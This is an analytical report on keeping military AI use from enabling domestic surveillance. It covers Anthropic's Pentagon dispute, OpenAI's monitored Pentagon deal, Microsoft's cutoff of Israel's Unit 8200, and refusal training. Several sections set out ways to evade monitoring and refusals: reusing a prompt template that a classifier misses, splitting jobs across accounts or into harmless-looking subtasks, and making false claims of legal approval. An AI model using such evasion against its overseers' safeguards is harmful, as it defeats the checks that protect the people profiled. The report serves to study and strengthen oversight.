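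The argument from predictability does not explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models, and any replacement may also refuse or fail unexpectedly. Deleting a contract term does not make a model more reliable, and Anthropic said it limited use in autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough for them. The argument is stronger against hidden or poorly understood refusals than against a published limit, which a commander can plan around.

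Officials could have kept control of military decisions by switching to another vendor. Anthropic accepted that the department could do this and offered to help, and Judge Lin's injunction left the department free to do it. The government replied that switching would not remove Claude from its contractors' products, and the appeals court accepted that checking every contractor's use would cause delay and expense. Judge Lin pointed out that procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum contains no mention of the contractor problem.

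The government is right that a company's chief executive should not have the final say over military operations, but its argument from accountability requires that somebody outside the department can see how the department uses the model. Hegseth, who wrote the "any lawful use" instruction, is an appointee, and Congress has not voted on whether an agency may use a language model to turn purchased location data into profiles of protesters. If an agency built such profiles on a classified network, few legislators would ever learn of them, and voters could not hold anyone responsible.

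### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and the California ruling.

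Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The petition was pending when he wrote on November 20, and no decision had appeared by December 5, 2026.

The designation under the 2018 law stays in force until a court or the department changes it. The California ruling may not be final either, since the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

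## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: monitoring run by the supplier

Anthropic could no longer monitor Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. OpenAI announced its own agreement on February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump's ban on Anthropic. After delivery, OpenAI planned to run the safeguards around its model and have security-cleared staff work alongside the military. The company wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post dated February 28, that it could then "independently verify" that the department respects three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

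Most public knowledge of the agreement comes from OpenAI, which has published excerpts but not the full contract. Parts of the monitoring were still only planned in the first weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that the red lines would depend partly on technical systems OpenAI had yet to build. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's U.S. national security policy work, saying that the safeguard terms "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had three months to settle them.

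### What each part should stop

Cloud-only hosting is mainly a limit on weapons. Military users send their requests to a model in a data centre, and OpenAI does not install the model on "edge" devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that cloud systems are also easier to cut off if something goes wrong. Cloud hosting alone would not hinder an analyst who wants profiles of several thousand likely protesters, because that job can run in a data centre, but each request would pass through a point where OpenAI can monitor it. OpenAI's post does not specify who owns the cloud or whether the department's administrators can access the model's weights there.

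The "safety stack" is a set of technical, policy and human controls between the model and its users. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would decide how the safeguards work and which models run where. He also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Such a refusal could stop the analyst's job before any profile comes back.

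The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can run and update. The monitor on Claude Gov could only record a risk score, which Anthropic never saw. If OpenAI's classifiers work as the company describes, OpenAI can read their scores and, without training a new model, correct a classifier when users find wording it fails to catch.

OpenAI's cleared engineers help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". People can notice things that a classifier cannot, such as what a project is for or where a dataset came from. OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means. The researchers might read prompts and approve projects, or they might only give advice when asked.

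### The surveillance clauses

The first published version of the agreement let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected that almost any constraint would satisfy this wording, and that an agency might not consider data it has bought to be private. After protests from users and employees, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

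On March 2 OpenAI published two more sentences. The first says the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through personal data it buys. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* quotes Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who welcomed this as a limit that current law lacks.

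On an ordinary reading, the protest profiles would break these terms, but Carson showed how a hostile Pentagon lawyer could argue that they do not. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, defines surveillance as acquiring communications, so analysing purchased records would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might not count either.

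The lawyer could also use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" to justify collecting data on Americans. Agencies have long described the Americans in their databases as incidental to a search for foreigners. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, applies this reasoning to the Muslim prayer app whose location data the military bought. If only 1 percent of the app's 98 million users were Americans, the purchase would cover nearly a million Americans, arguably without any deliberate tracking. EFF, the digital rights group, calls such qualifiers "weasel words". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, proposes defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results.

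OpenAI also announced that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. According to its post, serving them later would require "a new agreement", but Altman's version, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), requires only "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. The exclusion matters because these agencies buy much of the sensitive data. Laperruque asks what would stop them from having another part of the department run a job for them, or from using the system through a joint task force.

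OpenAI's understanding of the law was poor at first. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse bulk data bought on Americans. Transformer pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk phone location data and sees no need for a warrant. A supplier that accepts the Pentagon's account of the law could set its classifiers to ignore the use it promised to prevent.

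### How a classifier could detect the job

A classifier could catch the protest profiles by looking for prompts that combine a named private person, a location history and a question about political beliefs. OpenAI would choose a score above which the system blocks the request or flags it for review. A second program could count flags per account and look for the same request repeated with different names.

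The forbidden job can look like permitted work. A request to summarise one person's movements and contacts might concern a foreign spy, a soldier applying for a clearance or a protester. Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised this objection in a staff memo that leaked in March. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether its data concerns Americans or was bought "in sketchier ways". Users can often defeat a safeguard by misdescribing the data. He judged such approaches in military settings to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

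Amodei was attacking a competitor in the memo, and he later apologised for it, according to Fortune (2026). His percentages are a guess. But his technical point applies to any supplier, because an analyst can remove addresses and replace names with numbers before sending anything.

Speaking only for himself, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, gave a reason for more optimism in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on Windows on Theory. He wrote that no safety stack is perfect, but that it does not need to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because such surveillance is "mass".

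Suppose a classifier catches 1 percent of the requests in a surveillance job of 500 requests. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one flag is about 99 percent. The first flag would come after 100 requests on average. By then the agency would already have about a hundred profiles, but OpenAI could still stop the rest.

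This works only if the classifier's chance of catching each request doesn't depend on whether it missed the others. A script would use one template and change only the name, so a classifier that misclassifies the template as a routine background check will probably do so all 500 times. The classifier catches an average of 1 percent of requests in every row of the table below.

| How the agency runs the job | Chance of at least one flag |
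|---|---|
| 500 requests with independent misses | 99% |
| 50 requests covering ten people each, with independent misses | 39% |
| 500 requests from one template, with a 50% chance that the classifier is blind to it and a 2% catch rate otherwise | 50% |
| 500 requests from one template, with a 99% chance that the classifier is blind to it and a 100% catch rate otherwise | 1% |

The second row may be too pessimistic, because a prompt about ten people could be easier to recognise. In the last two rows, sending more requests barely changes the result, because a classifier that can't recognise the template will keep missing it. An operator can also search for such a template by trying a few phrasings and keeping one that passes. Transformer cites a 2025 report in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute said they could find "universal jailbreaks" (wording that defeats a model's safeguards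 across many requests) for every system they tested. Barak's argument is therefore sound when the user is careless, but much weaker when an agency prepares its prompts in advance.

### The cost of false alarms

Now suppose other users send a million legitimate requests over the same period, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. Reviewers get 1,000 false flags, plus about five real ones from the 500 surveillance requests. About one flag in 200 is real, and a reviewer who opens it sees only one question about one person.

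Counting flags by account makes the review manageable. If the million requests come from 2,000 accounts that send 500 each, an ordinary account produces half a flag on average, while the account running the surveillance job produces five. Reviewers who open only accounts with four or more flags would open three or four ordinary accounts, and would have about a 74 percent chance of catching the surveillance account. The agency can respond by splitting the job among ten accounts, so that each averages only half a flag from that work.

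False alarms also cluster by account, because an analyst who lawfully tracks foreign agents all day will send many requests that resemble the protest job. Reviewers may learn to ignore that account. To detect misuse more reliably, OpenAI would need to know who sent each request, link related accounts, and keep records long enough to see a pattern. The excerpts it has published from the agreement do not guarantee that it can do any of this.

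### After a flag

Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read a classified prompt, so a flagged prompt would have to go to OpenAI's few cleared researchers or engineers instead of its ordinary reviewers. They could see, for example, that somebody had asked for profiles of protesters, but the prompt might not include the order or legal memo behind the request. They would have to ask the department, whose lawyers might answer that the work is lawful.

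A cleared employee who doubts that answer has few ways to raise the concern. They could tell OpenAI managers who are also cleared for the details. They could also send a classified complaint to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but OpenAI's published terms mention no such channel. Going to the press could lead to prosecution. The engineers' jobs also depend on good relations with the military, and Tillipman reports that Altman told employees soon after the deal, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

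OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, doubts that this would help. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon often buys AI through more flexible agreements called "other transactions", in which the supplier's right to terminate depends on what the two sides negotiated. By the time OpenAI left, the profiles would already exist. The government might not let it leave, since the *Washington Post* reported that officials would use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

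The threat may still have some deterrent effect. Cloud hosting could let OpenAI switch the service off, which Anthropic could not do, and Congress would learn from a public break that something had gone wrong. To carry out the threat, however, OpenAI would have to give up the revenue and risk the treatment that Anthropic received, perhaps over a clause whose meaning is in dispute and with evidence it could not publish. A company would probably do this only for a very clear violation.

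### What OpenAI and the contract documents later revealed

In September 2026 a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI's amendment of February 27 has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of its text. The heading might mean that OpenAI monitors the Pentagon, that the Pentagon supervises OpenAI's software, or both. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the comparison is weak evidence.

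The amendment also confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, including at combatant commands, where officers direct operations. That puts them close enough to learn how units use the model. The visible text describes their task as helping government employees set up and use the system. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the same release included a written request for models with "minimal refusal rates", which both sides call a superseded draft.

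By then OpenAI had changed its account of its own role. In July it published principles for national security work, and its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the existing Pentagon agreement. The principles define mass domestic surveillance more broadly than the March clause. They cover analysis as well as collection, protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, and rule out retaliation against people for exercising their rights. The protest profiles fit this description well, at least if the agency means to act on them. But the principles ban analysis only when it is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so an agency could again cite its lawyers' approval.

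OpenAI now gives government oversight officials the main responsibility for monitoring. Audit logs and misuse classifiers supplement their oversight "where the risk warrants", and the company accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It also commits not to deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can oversee their use, and it may "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" if problems persist.

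In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI offers oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and promises to test tools that let them examine the inputs and outputs behind AI-assisted decisions. The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would keep the evidence. OpenAI also disclaims any "oversight role over the government", which is hard to reconcile with its February promise to verify the red lines independently.

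The later position is easier to defend in a democracy, and it sends warnings to a court or committee that can demand an explanation, which an OpenAI engineer can only request. But it helps only if the overseers get complete records and want to use them, and $5 million is a small sum for supervising the government's use of AI. EFF argues that technical assurances have never been enough to rein in surveillance agencies and cannot replace enforceable legal limits, an objection that applies to both positions.

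### How the government could get around the monitoring

An order to the supplier is the most direct route. Because OpenAI can update its classifiers, it can also loosen them, and the public would not see the change. Hegseth's January memorandum already told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, and she asks which clause takes precedence if the stack blocks something lawful. OpenAI claims "full discretion", but it has not published contract language that answers this. The appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic weakens OpenAI's position, because a supplier that can block requests during an operation has more control than Anthropic ever had over Claude.

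The department may not need to remove OpenAI either, because an agency with several companies' models on its classified networks can give the protest job to whichever company monitors least. Altman told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

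The agreement protects best against tampering. A department that can only send requests cannot retrain the model, and an administrator cannot quietly disconnect a classifier that OpenAI runs. OpenAI would also notice if the requests stopped arriving. These protections depend on OpenAI controlling the machines, which the public description does not establish.

Secrecy hinders human oversight more than it hinders the software. Even if the classifier flags the job and a cleared researcher understands it, Congress and the public may never hear of it. The agency can also hide the job's purpose from OpenAI by combining the purchased datasets on another system and sending the model only short, anonymous extracts.

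The government can also change the rules the contract refers to. OpenAI argues that its contract cites surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" instead means whatever is lawful at the time of use. Some of the cited limits are the department's own directives, and Hegseth can rewrite the one on autonomous weapons without asking Congress. Even if the text were frozen, the department could reinterpret it. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data without a warrant, so OpenAI's reviewers might have to apply a rule whose official interpretation they are not allowed to read.

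## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a supplier withdraws service

OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms, and Microsoft has already withdrawn services from a military customer. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, seven weeks after journalists reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could switch the services off because they ran in its own data centres. Anthropic cannot do the same with a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network.

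### Phone calls on Azure

The customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly the same work as the NSA. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on August 6, 2025, drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

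The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the whole population's calls. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit every day to build it a separate, customised area within Azure. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

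By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Some of this probably belonged to units other than Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. The military later moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

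Three intelligence sources said that the unit used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wants to arrest someone and lacks a good reason, the archive is where "they find the excuse". The leaked documents support the storage figures, but these accounts of how the unit used the calls come from unnamed sources.

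Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source doubted that Microsoft's Israeli executives were unaware, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it, but Microsoft's own findings soon contradicted this.

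### What Microsoft could and could not see

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the ministry once, after media reports and complaints from staff. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and within six weeks it had evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

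| Information | Could Microsoft's reviewers use it? |
|---|---|
| How much storage the ministry used, and in which country | Yes |
| Which AI services the ministry used | Yes |
| Microsoft's financial records and its staff's emails and messages | Yes |
| The files that the ministry stored | No, because Microsoft had promised customers privacy |
| Microsoft software on the ministry's own servers | No, because Microsoft has no view of those machines |
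| Israel's government cloud | No, because other companies supply it |

Both reviews used Microsoft's own records and staff, so the second succeeded largely because journalists had told the reviewers which unit, data centre and type of file to examine. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The unit had begun using Azure for the calls in 2022, so the project ran for about three years before the public learned of it, and Microsoft acted 50 days after that.

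Microsoft had a good reason not to open the files. Hospitals, newspapers and law firms also use Azure, and a supplier that searched its customers' files for misconduct would itself be conducting a kind of mass surveillance. But Microsoft could have learned more without reading them. It is unusual for a military intelligence unit to store thousands of terabytes of audio, and Microsoft could require any such customer to explain what the storage is for once it passes a set size.

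Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the case, confirms that neither the company nor its lawyers and consultants ever opened the ministry's files. Instead, Microsoft eventually gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A supplier can therefore withdraw service without proving what a customer has stored, as long as it is willing to act on strong circumstantial evidence.

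This approach would probably miss an analyst who wants profiles of several thousand likely protesters. If the agency has ten megabytes of records on each of 5,000 people, the job takes up 50 gigabytes, which is less than 1/200,000 of what the Israeli military kept in the Netherlands and too little for anyone to notice in a storage bill. To catch a job that small, the supplier would have to examine the requests, as OpenAI plans to do with classifiers, or hear about it from somebody involved.

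### What Microsoft switched off

Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry, which he did not name. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and said in its final report that it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups called the cut-off important but pressed the company to go further.

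The unit seems to have lost very little data. Military officials said it had prepared for the cut-off and backed up its files, according to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but their account is plausible because the unit had 50 days between the article and Microsoft's announcement. Copying 8,000 terabytes in that time requires an average speed of about 15 gigabits per second, which a large data centre can easily sustain. Ynetnews reports that the military moved the data hastily after the article appeared, possibly to Amazon's cloud, although neither the military nor Amazon commented.

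If Microsoft had frozen the account on August 6, it would have been acting on a newspaper article alone and might have cut off a military's data during a war. Instead, it spent weeks checking the story, which made its decision fairer but also gave the unit time to leave Microsoft's cloud.

Withdrawing a hosted AI model differs from withdrawing storage because a customer can copy its own recordings to another company's servers but cannot take the model's weights with it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the unit reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate the calls. It would have had to find other software for that work, but several companies sell it, so the withdrawal probably delayed the work more than it reduced what the unit could do. An agency would lose more if it depended on a model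 that was clearly better than the alternatives.

### Why Microsoft was able to withdraw

Microsoft controlled the machines and had little money at stake. In 2023 it estimated internally that its partnership with the unit would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. That is less than 0.1 percent of the company's revenue.

Microsoft had also come under pressure from employees and investors to stop supplying the unit. A Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025, and in late August protesters occupied Smith's office. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested. Sixty investors demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse AI, but together they held $80 million in shares, a tiny stake in a company worth trillions. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to assess Microsoft's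 human rights checks, according to The National (2026). The leaks and the staff protests probably mattered more than the pressure from investors.

European law added to the risk because the data was in the Netherlands and Ireland, where regulators can investigate how a company handles personal information. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over the calls, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

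A supplier would have a much harder time in a dispute with its own government. The U.S. government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened the company with the Defense Production Act. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it had neither of these powers over Microsoft.

Secrecy would help a home government even more. Microsoft's leaders in Washington state are not bound by Israeli secrecy law and could question their Israeli staff, yet they seem to have had trouble finding out how the ministry was using the company's systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the company investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open with headquarters about this use. If the customer were the NSA, the secrecy rules would cover headquarters too. Employees who gave a reporter documents about a classified project could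 go to prison, and without such documents Microsoft might not have carried out its second review.

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) describes Microsoft as a "surveillance intermediary", the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's term for a company that governments need for surveillance and that can therefore restrain it. Apple played this role with its own government when it refused to unlock an iPhone for the FBI after the San Bernardino shooting and fought the demand in court. But that dispute was public and concerned one phone, and the FBI dropped it after an outside party found another way in. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a company can restrain a secret surveillance programme that it helps to run.

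Berger thinks such companies matter because courts often defer to the government on national security and internal watchdogs have limits. He also sees a danger in letting a private firm end a security programme on its own judgement, since it could stop lawful and useful work as easily as abuse. He expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if withdrawals become common. This would make agencies less vulnerable to a supplier's mistakes but leave fewer outsiders able to object.

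### What followed in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026. According to Globes, he left after an investigation that had spread from Unit 8200 to other military units, and several managers responsible for governance left too. Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli office under its French subsidiary. The company did not mention an investigation when it announced his departure. Globes relies partly on unnamed industry sources.

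Microsoft's final report came out in June and left its findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and more regular reviews of how it applies its policies. It also said it would re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The case had shown that an employee with a foreign clearance may know about misuse and feel unable to tell headquarters. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through the "Trusted Technology Review" channel. The channel should help if employees trust it, though it depends on someone at the company knowing what a customer is doing. The Decoder points out that the report omits the departures in Israel and leaves open what the files contained.

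On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate a Microsoft data centre that they say hosts an Israeli military app for tracking Palestinians' movements, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). If they are right, another surveillance system kept running in the same country for more than a year after Microsoft withdrew service from Unit 8200. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal groups had that same day sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts.

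### Replacing Microsoft with Amazon and Google

Israel already had other suppliers when Microsoft withdrew. In 2021 Google and Amazon had signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Another joint investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian, republished by The Wire, describes leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The documents show that the contract bars the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their ordinary terms of service. A company that cut Israel off would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

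Israeli officials wrote this clause because they feared a supplier under pressure from staff or shareholders might "cease to sell them services". Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept such terms. Four years before Microsoft withdrew service, the government had thus chosen suppliers that promised not to do so. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon. Globes reports estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google by May 2026, and that the ministry expected to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

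Google said that the contract's terms had not changed and that the reporting was misleading. Amazon said it had no "visibility into their workloads", meaning what its customers run on its machines. EFF wrote to both companies about their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

Withdrawing service can still be worthwhile when the customer has alternatives. It imposes costs and delays, and in this case it made Microsoft's findings public. But it would stop a surveillance programme only if the customer could not do the work itself and either every capable supplier refused the work or a law barred them all from doing it. One source familiar with the Azure project told +972 that buying servers would have been considerably cheaper than using Microsoft's.

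### The other four routes

Israel had little power to order Microsoft to keep the service running, because the company's headquarters and the main data centre were abroad. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, where foreign regulators have less reach and Israel could more easily enforce an order.

Modifying the system would not have helped the unit either, because it did not control Azure and could not have stopped Microsoft from closing the unit's subscriptions. But the unit could copy its files, which was enough to get around the withdrawal because the service was storage.

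Secrecy protected the project for about three years, helped by Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files and by the separate area within Azure. The Nimbus contract reportedly goes further by requiring Google or Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court secretly orders the company to hand over Israeli data. The company would do this by making a coded payment within 24 hours of transferring the data. The amount would be based on the telephone code of the country involved, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States or 3,900 for Italy. Amazon denied having any process for evading such secrecy orders, and Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. If the reports are correct, the payment would come too late to keep that data from investigators, but Israel would learn of an inquiry that the court meant to keep secret.

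Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance was only a company policy, so Israel could get around it without changing any law. Under Nimbus, according to the leaked Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms are close to the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth later demanded from American suppliers, but Nimbus also includes a penalty for leaving.

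## Models trained to refuse domestic surveillance

Microsoft acted about three years after Unit 8200 began storing calls on Azure. A refusal by the model would come before the first profile is created. The supplier trains this behaviour into the weights, so it remains in the model on a closed network. It does not depend on a leak, a cleared reviewer or a company willing to lose a customer. But the model has to recognise a prohibited task from the text of the request, which the analyst controls.

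### How a supplier makes a refusal policy

A refusal policy starts as a written rule. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains such rules, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec.

A supplier can train a model to follow a rule against domestic surveillance. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model answers difficult prompts, criticises its answers against written principles and rewrites them. The supplier trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the supplier adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The finished model tends to decline requests like those in its training without needing to look up the rule, but it may fail to decline a request that looks different.

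Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before every user's request. On a government network, the agency or its contractor would normally write it. They might state that the users are cleared analysts who handle classified reports, which would prevent many pointless refusals. They might also state that lawyers have approved every dataset on the system, which the model has no way to check.

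Finally, the supplier tests the model for two errors: helping with forbidden jobs and refusing permitted ones. The supplier can easily reduce either error by accepting more of the other, but reducing both requires a model that is better at telling forbidden jobs from permitted ones.

### A sample rule and four requests

A rule against the protest profiles might read:

> Do not collect, infer or rank information about the politics, religion, associations or movements of U.S. persons in bulk. A job is "in bulk" if it covers more than 20 people, or if it selects people by a shared trait, such as attending a protest, instead of by evidence about each person. Treat a series of small tasks as one job if they serve the same purpose. A court order that names or specifically describes the people lifts this limit. If the order or the people's status is unclear, ask for proof before starting.

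The number 20 is arbitrary. The words about a shared trait stop an agency from profiling 19 protest organisers and staying under the limit.

| Request | What the rule requires | What the model can tell from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator attaches a warrant for one suspect's phone records and asks for a timeline of his movements | Help | The attachment looks like a warrant |
| An analyst asks for a profile of everyone likely to join a protest | Refuse | The purpose and the scale |
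| The analyst gets the same profiles through a dozen separate tasks | Refuse | Somebody wants a table cleaned or a program written |
| The analyst asks for the profiles and falsely claims that a court approved them | Ask for the order, then refuse | The analyst claims to have approval |

Even a search under a warrant can break the 20-person limit. The suspect's phone records may list 300 contacts, and the investigator will want to identify them, which the limit forbids unless the warrant covers them too. An exception for contacts would help the investigator, but it would also let an agency start with one organiser and profile everyone that person knows.

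The analyst could split the bulk search into separate tasks, asking for one program that lists the phones present in a city square on a given afternoon, another that finds where each phone spends the night, and a third that matches those addresses to a purchased directory of names. Traffic planners and marketing firms make similar requests. Once the model has written the programs, the agency can run them on five thousand phones or five million without using the model again. The sentence about small tasks helps only when the model can detect that the tasks are connected.

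A competent forger can also fool a model that demands proof. The model might notice that a document names a nonexistent court or gives an impossible date, but it cannot call the court clerk to confirm that the document is real. The analyst may sincerely believe that the work was approved, because a supervisor wrongly told them so.

### How often current models refuse

In tests, models respond very differently to open requests and disguised ones. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, including mass surveillance and the targeting of critics. The requests had six levels of difficulty, and other language models graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. GPT-5.4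 refused to build a system that would use facial recognition to identify protest organisers, saying it would "enable mass surveillance, repression, and targeted abuse".

At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code openly served an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude refused once, when the code identified political dissidents for disruption. An agency that divides up the protest job would remove the clues that Hall left in the code, so its requests should be even harder to recognise.

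Suppliers can train models to do better. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic now uses his test both to train and to evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it. A model trained on a test may do well on it and still fail on new cases, so scenarios the developers have not seen are better evidence. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports later results on 103 such scenarios, in which Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. The article concludes that training a model to refuse a dictator also makes it less useful, but the test cannot show this because it does not measure how often the model turns down ordinary work.

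Models help with less explicit requests much more often. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 requests for help in shifting power, none of which specified a method, and sent each request once to each of 24 American and Chinese models. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing significant that advanced the request.

| What the user wanted | Average refusal rate |
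|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce another party's power | 14.5% |
| To take power from another party | 23.6% |
| To take power from one individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

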